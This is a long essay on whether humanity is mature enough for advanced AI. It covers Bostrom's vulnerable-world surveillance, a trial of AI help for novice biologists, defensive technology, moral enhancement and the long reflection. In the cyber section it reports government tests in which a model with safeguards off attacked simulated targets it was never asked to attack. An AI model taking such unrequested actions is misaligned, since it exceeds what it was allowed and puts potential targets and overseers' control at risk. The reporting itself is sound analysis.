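Bostrom rejects ending technological development altogether as unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but thinks this mostly buys time. He argues that to be generally able to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, the world would need policing that can stop almost any terrible crime before it happens and global governance that can make states cooperate.

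To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones round their neck. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Building it would take years, but warning of a new danger might come only days or hours ahead, so he raises the possibility of doing so in advance and leaving the system mostly unused.

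Bostrom himself lists many of the dangers of global surveillance and governance. A despot could use the system against rebels, a majority could use it to crush unpopular ways of life, and a bad ideology that captured a world government might never lose power. He says his argument counts in favour of surveillance and global governance but doesn't settle whether they would be good overall. Critics often miss this, though he does state flatly in his summary that a general capacity to deal with dangerous inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance.

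The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of would-be destroyers isn't fixed. He argues that oppression creates such people, so a surveillance state could produce more of the enemies it was built to catch. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is not evidence, but the objection is reasonable and, if true, would weaken Bostrom's case for surveillance. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He admits that the map would be very complex. A detailed one might also help someone looking for a black ball.

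In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Good vaccines or masks could also stop an engineered disease, and a state that watches everybody might have no interest in stopping it. In the debate that followed, a defender of Bostrom replied that a black ball technology is by definition one that vaccines and masks fail to stop. This is true, but then the disagreement is about whether any such technology exists. Another reader made the better objection that inventing a vaccine at the same time as a disease doesn't make people safe, because the disease can spread after escaping once, while the vaccine has to reach almost everybody.

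Another essay, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, warns that worldwide surveillance would raise the risk of totalitarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. This objection should be especially serious for people who think humanity is too immature for AI, because the same immature humanity would run the surveillance. Russell saw a similar difficulty when he imagined injections that made people kind and asked who would control their use.

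### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous biology is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The others had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

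Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though this too could have been chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

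The trial is less reassuring than its headline results. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of their odds of success. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent to finish with AI and 12 per cent without it, so they overestimated both the amateurs and the AI. Unlike a terrorist, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But the trial did not test trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. The models are also more than a year old, and no similar laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

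AI systems already do much of the work in cyber security themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models were completing longer and longer cyber tasks on their own. In September it published tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in about three of every ten runs the model attacked simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack, compared with about one in sixteen for an earlier OpenAI model. These results show that AI is getting better at attacking and sometimes attacks without being told to, but they don't show whether attackers benefit more than defenders, because the institute did not measure how well defenders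 would do with the same model.

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the finalists found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37 per cent in the semi-finals a year earlier. They also found eighteen real flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost was about $152 per task. Defenders need this kind of progress in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But the competition tested only whether the systems could produce working repairs, not whether hospitals and small firms would install them.

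### Building defences before the danger spreads

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues against banning superintelligence because an AI able to design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. That's a fair point, and people who talk only about misuse tend to forget it, but designing a vaccine is often the quick part. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, by which time the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people. AI would also have to speed up testing, manufacture and delivery, and some of that work involves waiting to see what happens in human bodies.

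Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can adapt to it with familiar methods. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model rarely has enough context to tell an advertisement from an attempt to steal a password. They would therefore put most of the defences in email filters, web browsers and the systems that attackers target. This works well for fraud, where a filter can miss a few messages without disaster, but a defence against an engineered disease might be far too weak even if it failed only once in a thousand attacks.

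In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters, vaccines and software that can be proved free of certain flaws. This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin distrusts central control and wants to avoid mass surveillance. In case these defences aren't ready in time, he suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

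*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defenders would need good enough protection against every weapon of mass destruction, while an attacker needs only one that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that defensive research can also help attackers. Air filters in schools are still worth having despite both objections, because clean air also protects people from ordinary flu and it is difficult to see how a terrorist could misuse it.

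Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the first system to reach a new capability is usually expensive and in few hands, but that the cost then falls quickly until many people can have it. She thinks trying to stop this spread permanently would require very intrusive controls and probably fail. She wants governments and companies to strengthen defences in the interval before the capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Her proposal lets development continue, but it depends on somebody noticing the dangerous capability early and telling the right people. The buffer must also be long enough to put the defences in place. Twelve months would be ample for a browser company to send out a repair, which can be done in days, but far too short to fit a country's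 schools with air filters, which takes years.

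## What it would mean for a society to be mature

Toner's adaptation buffer helps only a society that notices a danger, agrees on a response and carries it out in time. Maturity means a society's lasting ability to foresee, judge, agree, restrain itself and correct its mistakes. The definition includes "lasting" because a frightened country may behave well for a year and then forget its reasons for doing so.

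### Whether a society can be mature at all

It is too simple to define a mature society as one with many mature people in it, or with mature people in charge, for reasons the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explained in *Group Agency* (2011). Someone might define it that way because only people can be wise or patient in the ordinary sense. Plato took a similar view when he argued that a state was wise because its rulers were.

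Their argument applies to any small committee. Suppose three commissioners have to decide whether to delay an AI system, and they agree to do so only if the system is dangerous and a delay would make it safer. Anna believes both. Ben thinks the system is dangerous but that a delay would achieve nothing. Carla thinks the system is already safe enough, though a delay would make it safer. A majority therefore believes the system is dangerous, and a majority believes a delay would help, but a majority votes against the delay. These majority positions contradict each other even though each commissioner's views are consistent. The commissioners can avoid this by voting only on the two questions and accepting the conclusion that follows, but then they will order a delay that two of them oppose.

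A group's rules can make its decisions wiser or more foolish than its members are. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent with beliefs and aims of its own, even though it consists only of people and the way they are organised.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether this could be true of a whole civilisation. His best example of a virtue that belongs to a group is science, in which biased and fallible researchers produce reliable knowledge because their institutions weed out mistakes. On most of the accounts he surveys, good results alone don't make a group virtuous. A market, for example, may make everybody richer without anybody in it aiming at that. He concludes that humanity has institutions for reflection but not enough control over what it does, so it has little autonomy at present, though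 more than a few centuries ago.

Toby Ord is more willing to treat humanity as one agent. In *The Precipice*, he writes that it lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He calls humanity's large-scale strengths and weaknesses civilisational virtues and vices. The virtues include prudence, patience, and compassion towards animals. He leaves open whether they matter morally in themselves or are only a useful way to diagnose humanity's problems. The second reading is safer because it doesn't assume that humanity is already an agent.

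A civilisation's virtues can also conflict with its members' interests. A woman who saves for her old age gets the money herself, but a patient civilisation asks people alive now to give something up for people who aren't born yet. Sandberg admits that this kind of patience may leave the living worse off. For example, a sick person may die during a wise delay and miss its benefits.

### Ready over fifty years but not over five

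For individuals, the law usually sets different thresholds of maturity for different activities. Most Americans can drive at sixteen, vote at eighteen and buy beer at twenty-one. A society could likewise be mature enough for software that writes advertisements but not for software that helps anybody design a disease.

Collective readiness means being mature enough for a given capability arriving at a given speed. Suppose AI will eventually do the work of forty people in every hundred, and no new jobs replace theirs. If careers last forty years and workers are evenly spread by age, 2.5 people in every hundred retire each year. If the change takes fifty years, AI replaces 0.8 workers a year, so employers can leave some posts empty when people retire, and nobody has to be dismissed. If it takes five years, AI replaces eight workers a year. Only 12.5 people retire in that time, so at least 27.5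 lose their jobs in mid-career, even if employers hire no young people. The society is ready for the slow change but not the fast one, although the technology, people and institutions are the same in both cases.

Laws have a similar problem. Suppose a parliament needs three years to notice a harm, argue about it and pass a law. If a dangerous ability doubles every three years, systems will be twice as capable when the law takes effect as when the parliament started. If the ability doubles every four months, it will double nine times in that period, and systems will be 512 times as capable. Even a parliament that works very well by historical standards could therefore pass laws designed for systems that are no longer in use.

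The statement "humanity is not mature enough for AI" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which AI and how soon. It also follows that a society can become ready either by improving itself or by slowing the technology down.

### One capacity without the others

The word "maturity" suggests that its parts grow together, as they more or less do in a person. In societies they often don't.

A society can foresee a problem without agreeing on what to do about it. In 1965, scientists advising US President Lyndon Johnson warned him that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than three times what they were then. Plenty of people knew what would happen, but rival countries and industries could not agree on who should give up what.

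A society can also agree on a course and still be unable to correct its mistakes. From 1958 China's government carried out the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform farming and industry within a few years. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain based on those figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued the campaign. Tens of millions of people starved. A less united country would probably have stopped sooner, because someone with power would have refused to go along.

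Bostrom's hypothetical "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could solve coordination problems. But as Sandberg points out, the definition doesn't cover how well it would deliberate, and it might be "a profoundly unvirtuous state" even while it reduced risk. With no rival to compare itself with and nobody outside to object, it could make an error permanent. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks the world's main problem is disunity.

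Self-restraint doesn't guarantee moral judgement either. The Spartans were famous for their discipline but lived off the labour of the helots, a people they had enslaved.

Finally, the people who judge well may not be the people who decide. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. American scientists had badly underestimated its yield, and fallout landed on inhabited atolls. The islanders petitioned the United Nations that April to stop the tests, but the United States continued testing there until 1958. The same could happen with AI on a larger scale. Even if nine in ten voters want a company to test a new model for another year, the company can release it tomorrow if no law requires the extra testing.

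A society can be strong in some of these capacities and weak in others, so combining them into a single score would be misleading. A society that is good at correcting mistakes can get by with poor foresight as long as its mistakes are small. For example, it can withdraw a harmful drug, compensate the victims and test the next drug more carefully. But if one mistake could be final, skill at correcting mistakes can't make up for poor foresight or weak restraint.

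### Whether human nature is the problem

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the fault lies in people themselves. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) develops an argument they had been making since 2008. For most of humanity's existence, people lived in small groups where everyone knew each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Evolution shaped human morality for that life, so people care about their families and neighbours but little about strangers, and more about this year than the next century.

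Technology has since changed what people can do far more than what they care about. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the means to destroy the world. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) expect perhaps millions of people to gain such means this century, through biological weapons, AI and other technologies. In a population of billions, at least a few will be wicked enough to use them. Persson and Savulescu call the worst outcome "Ultimate Harm", which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.

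They also claim that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Anybody with a car can kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but most drivers never get a chance to save that many lives, because somebody else must already be in danger and the driver must be able to help. A life also depends on many conditions, and the failure of just one can end it. Killing a woman takes away all the good years she had left, but saving her once doesn't guarantee her those years, because something else may kill her next week.

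Persson and Savulescu then argue that moral education is probably too weak to close the gap. Since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, morality has improved very little compared with technology, and people often fail to do what they know to be right. Altruism and a sense of justice, which Persson and Savulescu regard as the core of morality, seem to have a partly biological basis. They therefore argue that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen these traits, such as drugs or genetic changes, which they call moral bioenhancement.

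Persson and Savulescu's argument is better at identifying the problem than at solving it, since they had few treatments to suggest. They mentioned hormonal castration for paedophiles, and proposed making men in general more like the men whose empathy and aggression resemble women's. They conceded that finding proper treatments would take time, "quite possibly too much time", but they did not want to halt science in the meantime, because only science could discover the treatments. One can therefore accept nearly all they say about human immaturity and still reject the conclusion that humanity should wait.

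### Free to fall

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British bioethicist John Harris attacked an early version of this argument for threatening freedom. He favours improving people's intelligence by technical means, so he has no general objection to altering human nature. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks virtue requires that freedom, because a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. He would not want to give up freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice.

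Persson and Savulescu replied that a treatment causing people to do right more often would not take away their freedom, whether or not people can be free when earlier causes fully determine what they do. If they can, treated people are as free as naturally kind people, who also find cruelty almost impossible. If they can't, people's freedom limits how well any treatment can work.

This is a good answer to the worry that treated people would be robots, but it doesn't address who gives the treatment or whether anybody may refuse it. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that if safe moral enhancements ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory. A government that compels its citizens to take a drug restricts their freedom even if the drug does not. The government would also have to decide which dispositions count as moral, and Russell had already pointed out that rulers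 with a science of character would be tempted to produce obedience. Andersson (2014) states another objection in the title of his essay, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. People too selfish to deal with climate change may also be too selfish to accept a treatment that would make them less so.

Harris also called the claim about harm "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard, probably saving more lives in a few minutes than most murderers take. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu answered that such rescues are rare. They added that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while a few people could start a new epidemic by releasing the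 virus in major airports.

They seem right about what one person can do on an ordinary day, but their own examples suggest that institutions change what people can do and are likely to do. They say most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the best aid agencies, though the agencies deserve part of the credit. They also observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures discourage them from taking those lives, which requires no medical intervention.

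Harris's other strong point is that wickedness is only part of the danger. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and Harris doubts that better motives would make anybody less stupid or careless. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say only that moral improvement is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Their concession matters for the idea of maturity because someone with good motives can still cause a catastrophe by misreading a warning light. Bostrom doubted that better character would help much even against deliberate destruction.

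### Better conditions instead of better natures

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell reject the idea that evolution left people with a fixed and narrow morality. Many societies have abolished slavery, accepted that all people have rights, and begun to protect animals. This happened within a few centuries, much too quickly for human biology to have changed. So the same human nature can produce very different moralities, and Buchanan and Powell set out to explain the conditions that lead to each.

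Buchanan and Powell compare morality with the armour of a water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to grow, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. They suggest that people similarly develop hostility to outsiders where there are signs of threat from other groups, such as disease, scarcity and violent competition, because in the distant past those signs usually meant danger. Where people are safe and can gain from trading with strangers, concern for outsiders can spread, although it doesn't do so automatically. Groups that could adjust in this way would have done better than groups that treated every stranger as an enemy.

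They therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. It can shrink again if those conditions disappear, or if enough people wrongly believe they have. Some politicians gain by spreading that belief. In *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) proposes "moral institutional design". If researchers learned how different environments bring out different moralities, societies could deliberately create environments that favour inclusion.

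The theory is plausible but far from proven, because it relies on guesses about how early humans lived, for which there is little direct evidence. In a review also titled *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Gibbard finds the book's main thesis highly plausible but wants to know why people find some moral criticisms convincing and dismiss others. The book's term for the ability to examine and change one's own norms, "open-ended normativity", doesn't fully explain that ability. But much of the book's case doesn't depend on prehistory. The important question now is whether people's moral dispositions can change, as *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* also notes, and the end of legal slavery is evidence about that.

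In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) object that an earlier version of the argument explains hostility to outsiders but leaves out much else that is wrong with human morality. Parents favour their own children even when no other group threatens them. People care more about one child they can see than about a thousand in a statistic, and more about the near future than the distant one. They also distinguish official morality from practice. European Union law requires full regard for the welfare of animals, but farmers in the EU breed and kill them by the billion. Few rich countries have met the UN's old target of giving 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid.

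By this stage the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Persson and Savulescu called their proposal "cautious" and treated biological treatment as one means among several, and Buchanan and Powell had no objection in principle to trying it. They still disagreed about how much institutions could achieve without biological treatment. For AI, institutions are the more practical option, because nobody has a moral drug that works and advanced AI may arrive before anybody does. But Buchanan and Powell's theory is weakest at explaining faults such as bias towards the near future, and a society with that bias will tend to take the benefits of AI now and leave the dangers for later.

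If Buchanan and Powell are right, a fast technology can also make a society less mature. In the five-year example, more than a quarter of the workforce loses its jobs in mid-career. Insecurity of that kind makes people turn on outsiders, so rival groups would find it harder to agree just when the society most needed them to. A country might pass every reasonable test of maturity before a technology arrives and fail the same tests two years later because of it.

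### The trouble with adolescence

Nobody has ever observed a mature civilisation. Sagan hoped for a radio signal from one, but until it comes, nobody knows what such a civilisation would do differently or whether any exist. This limits the metaphor of humanity as a teenager, which is common in discussions of maturity and AI, because teenagers live among adults who know roughly what growing up involves and can tell when it has happened.

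Ord's calculation of humanity's age, which he also gives in Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, doesn't fill the gap, because species do not become wise just by getting old. Horseshoe crabs, for example, have existed for hundreds of millions of years without becoming wise. The calculation estimates how much time humanity might have left, which is a good reason to be careful with it, but it doesn't show whether humanity will be wiser in ten thousand years.

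Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and says it is inevitable. In a real rite of passage, elders who have been through it decide when the young are ready and usually make sure that they survive. Amodei also writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which leaves out who is handing over the power and who is receiving it. A few companies, including his own, are building these systems, and a few governments could stop them. Most people will not be asked, so it would be strange to describe what these few are doing as a stage in humanity's growing up.

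The metaphor doesn't settle whether a grown-up would be more cautious. Kevin Frazier, who teaches AI law, agrees with Amodei in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that lawmakers should be humble and follow the evidence. He concludes that "adult" governance would let people build most ordinary AI without permission and intervene only against dangers at the frontier that evidence has already proven. He would also put expiry dates on AI laws, so that legislators have to check whether the laws work. The expiry dates are a good example of correcting mistakes. But anyone who thinks the first proof of a danger might be a disaster will find his standard of evidence reckless and call the opposite policy "adult".

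### Who gets to call whom immature

Judging whether societies are mature has a bad history. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He made an exception for children and for "backward states of society", whose people he thought were still in their childhood. He considered despotism legitimate for them if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

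Mill meant the exception to be temporary. Its weakness is that the despot decides when the improvement is complete, and he loses his position if he says that it is. The League of Nations used a similar idea after the First World War when it placed former German and Ottoman territories under the rule of other countries, saying their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". The Marshall Islands passed to Japan in this way, and after the Second World War to the United States, which governed them as a United Nations trust territory. The United States was therefore responsible for preparing the islanders to govern themselves when it refused their request to end the nuclear tests. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a people's lack of preparation should not be a pretext for delaying its independence.

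Judgements of immaturity can still be correct. Some governments are unfit to hold certain weapons, and perhaps all are. But it matters who makes the judgement and whom it restrains. Mill's exception took power from people who had little and gave it to people who already had a great deal. A rule that nobody may build a certain kind of AI, including the countries and companies best able to build it, would shift power in the opposite direction.

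Amodei's proposal that democracies deny advanced chips to authoritarian states falls somewhere in between. It targets governments that deny self-rule to their own citizens, which is a real difference from Mill. But the countries that would keep the chips would also judge who else is fit to have them.

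## The argument for waiting until humanity understands itself

Nobody would have to judge which countries are fit to hold advanced AI if every country agreed to do without it for a while. One argument for this is that humanity doesn't yet understand itself well enough to use such power, and would understand itself better later. People often put the argument in a single sentence, but it needs five premises:

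1. To use transformative AI well, people must know what is good and what they want.
2. They don't know this well enough.
3. If they waited, they would learn it.
4. If they deployed the AI first, they might lock in a mistake, so that nobody could ever correct it.
5. They can afford to wait, and they are able to.

Therefore humanity should wait. The fifth premise, about the drawbacks of delay and the rivalry between states and companies, is independent of the other four.

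### Motives, values and method

A society trying to understand itself could study how human motives work, what is worth valuing, or how to settle questions about value. For example, a president who controls a very powerful AI might know that she is vain and hire advisers who contradict her, but still not know whether a computer program that claims to suffer deserves protection. Even after her advisers had argued about it for a year, she might not know what kind of evidence should settle the question.

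Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that human values probably have weak points like those of machine-learning systems, so even an aligned AI could corrupt them by accident. An image-recognition system trained on daytime photographs may fail at night, and someone can fool it by making a small change to a picture. Similarly, an AI that does everything its owner asks might within months give him more power than any king ever had, in situations his conscience has never dealt with.

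*Human safety problem*, a wiki page of quotations, includes the "pessimistic thought" that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone becomes much more powerful. Robert Mugabe preached reconciliation when he took office in Zimbabwe in 1980, and by early 1983 his soldiers were massacring civilians in Matabeleland. But he may have been ruthless all along, and people who seek power aren't typical, so such cases don't show that power would corrupt everyone.

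Ignorance about values is a different problem, because it affects people with good motives too. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle in an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but he thought slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally bad mistakes that they can't see either.

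Chemists who disagree can run an experiment, but philosophers have no agreed procedure of this kind. Dai uses "metaphilosophy" to mean the study of how philosophy works and makes progress. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* explains his worry that an AI might hold bad assumptions about ethics or infinity and still have enough practical intelligence to cause a disaster. He would like people to understand philosophical method well enough to program it. An AI could instead learn philosophy from human examples, but it might also learn the mistakes in them.

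Waiting would probably help most with understanding human motives, since psychologists can study them in experiments. However, no experiment can test how a volunteer would act with control of the world, and rulers could misuse the results, as Russell feared. Progress on values is slower and harder to recognise. Hardly anybody works on metaphilosophy, so extra time would achieve little there unless more people took it up.

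### How much people need to know

The first premise is false for most uses of AI. A laboratory can use AI to develop a malaria vaccine without knowing whether pleasure is the only good, because dying of malaria is bad on nearly every view of the good life. MacAskill generalises this point in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The philosopher John Rawls listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People can pursue these without agreeing on where society should end up.

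The premise is more plausible for choices that are both enormous and permanent. Suppose companies could create billions of digital minds. If those minds can suffer, treating them as ordinary software under the law could be worse than slavery. But if the law gives them votes and they feel nothing, people will have handed over their governments for no reason. A general preference for health and peace doesn't settle which of these mistakes to risk.

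It's hard to deny that people are ignorant about questions like this. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, roughly a third leaned towards each of the three main families of ethical theory, which base morality on duties, results and character. But the outcomes that people fear most from AI, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, are bad on nearly every ethical theory. A dictator doesn't need more moral philosophy to know that using AI to imprison his critics is wrong. So the second premise is true, but it explains only some of the danger. The rest comes from people who already know they are doing wrong, and waiting for philosophy to advance would do little to stop them.

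### The long reflection

The best-known plan for dealing with moral ignorance is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out what is good before making irreversible choices. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then reflect until it was confident about the broad outline of its goal. Finally, it would achieve its potential, perhaps by taking bold steps such as genetically improving human biology.

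MacAskill described a grander version in 2018. MichaelA records that he imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable, and in another interview he suggested a million years. He thinks this is a modest amount of time for a civilisation that could last billions of years. If humanity lasts one billion years, ten thousand years of reflection equal about seven hours in an eighty-year life, which is less time than many people spend choosing a career.

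He would keep as many options open as possible in the meantime and commit only to improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater empathy and better knowledge of the world. He also thought AI systems should supply arguments while people kept the final judgement, or handed it over only gradually. He said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell very capable machines to work out what is right and then do it.

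Ord and MacAskill both place the long reflection after humanity has become safe, and MacAskill also assumes far more technology and intelligence than exist now. It is therefore not a plan for doing philosophy before building AI, though people sometimes cite it as one. In an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant pointed out that most people expect advanced AI within a century or two, while Ord's reflection could take many centuries. Its conclusions might come too late to affect how people build that AI.

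Other writers do want to wait. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess argues that people should not create such machines until they are "completely certain" that the machines would not prove harmful. But he also thinks nobody can know what the machines will be like before creating them, so his condition can never be met and his deferral amounts to a permanent ban. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) is more open about the possibility of a permanent ban, saying that people should not build superhuman general-purpose AI now and perhaps should never build it. His case rests on the danger of losing control and on his belief that safer systems can provide nearly all the benefits, so it does not depend on humanity learning anything about itself during the wait.

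MacAskill has since loosened his proposal. In *Viatopia*, he calls the long reflection only one possible form of a society that is on track for a near-best future but doesn't yet know what that future is. Such a society would need to keep its options open, encourage people to examine their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. These conditions could hold while technology kept changing, which makes them easier to accept than ten thousand years of restraint.

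### Whether safety comes before the hard choices

The fourth premise, about lock-in, is the strongest reason for reflecting early. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argued that launching a superintelligence with humanity's 2025 values could itself be a catastrophe by the standards of wiser people later. If a superintelligence had begun enforcing Aristotle's values in 330 BC, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

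Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* replies that humanity can't make itself safe first and leave the big choices for later. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for instance, states might have to create a world government or let one country keep all the warheads. Either would be the kind of permanent political decision that the reflection was supposed to examine. MacAskill also hoped that the people reflecting might have improved their own intelligence, but whether to do that is one of the main things they would need to reflect on.

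This objection is right about the order of events, but some early choices are less permanent than others. A treaty with an expiry date removes fewer options than a world government with an army. People who want both safety and open options can try to pick measures that provide some of each, although *Long reflection*, a forum article on the idea, notes that one may argue against treating them as two separate stages.

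Lukas Gloor, whose essay *MichaelA* quotes at length, objects to the view that if humanity merely survives, wiser descendants can decide everything else. He argues that careful and compassionate descendants would avoid most terrible futures anyway, and that the worst futures are likely to come about because events go wrong by accident and such people never gain control. Survival is valuable because it keeps the option of reflecting, but somebody must still make it likely that the right sort of people get to use it.

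### Hanson's objection

In Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the American economist Robin Hanson argues that a long reflection would require a stifling world government. Within a few decades, many small choices by ordinary people add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For example, millions of people bought cars and shops moved to the edge of town without any parliament voting to rebuild the world's cities around the car, and going back would now mean rebuilding the suburbs. An authority trying to prevent every change of this kind for centuries would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic.

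Hanson also doubts that such a period would ever end. People would get used to a world in which everybody discusses values and nothing much happens, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

Ord warned that a world government could lead to global totalitarianism, and guessed that existential security would need only the bare minimum of binding international rules. In the discussion of Hanson's article, one defender said that a reflecting society could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another participant answered that reversal is always a matter of cost and coordination, so nothing short of extinction is irreversible at a high enough cost.

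That answer is too quick, because some changes are so much harder to reverse than others that a government can treat them differently. Launching a self-copying probe out of the solar system is harder to reverse than adopting a fashion or building a suburb. An agreement to launch no such probes for a century would leave most of life unaffected. But such a narrow rule also protects less, because human values could still change gradually into ones that people would have rejected if asked. Hanson's objection therefore defeats the case for a period of reflection that tries to hold all of society still, but not the case for banning a few specific acts.

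Another of Hanson's critics pointed out that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with very little technological change, and that many people still vote against such change. This makes a long pause seem more possible than Hanson suggests, but it supports his fear that people would never want to end one. The dispute is also partly about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of copied human minds that many readers find horrifying, and in the discussion he preferred even an unregulated version of that economy to endless reflection.

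### Whether time brings wisdom

There is a simple argument for the third premise. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that people who may be badly confused should put future generations in a better position to solve the hard questions, because those generations will have more time and, he hopes, more intelligence and knowledge. The argument works only if the questions have answers that more thought would find.

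Stocker doubts that human values would converge with enough reflection. He follows Isaiah Berlin, a British philosopher who held that some ways of life are each worth choosing but can't be combined. Athens gave its citizens political freedom and Sparta gave them discipline and a common purpose, but no amount of study would produce a city with the best of both. Christian and classical ideals have also lived side by side in Europe for two thousand years without merging. If values are like this, philosophers could reflect for ten thousand years and still produce a list of incompatible societies.

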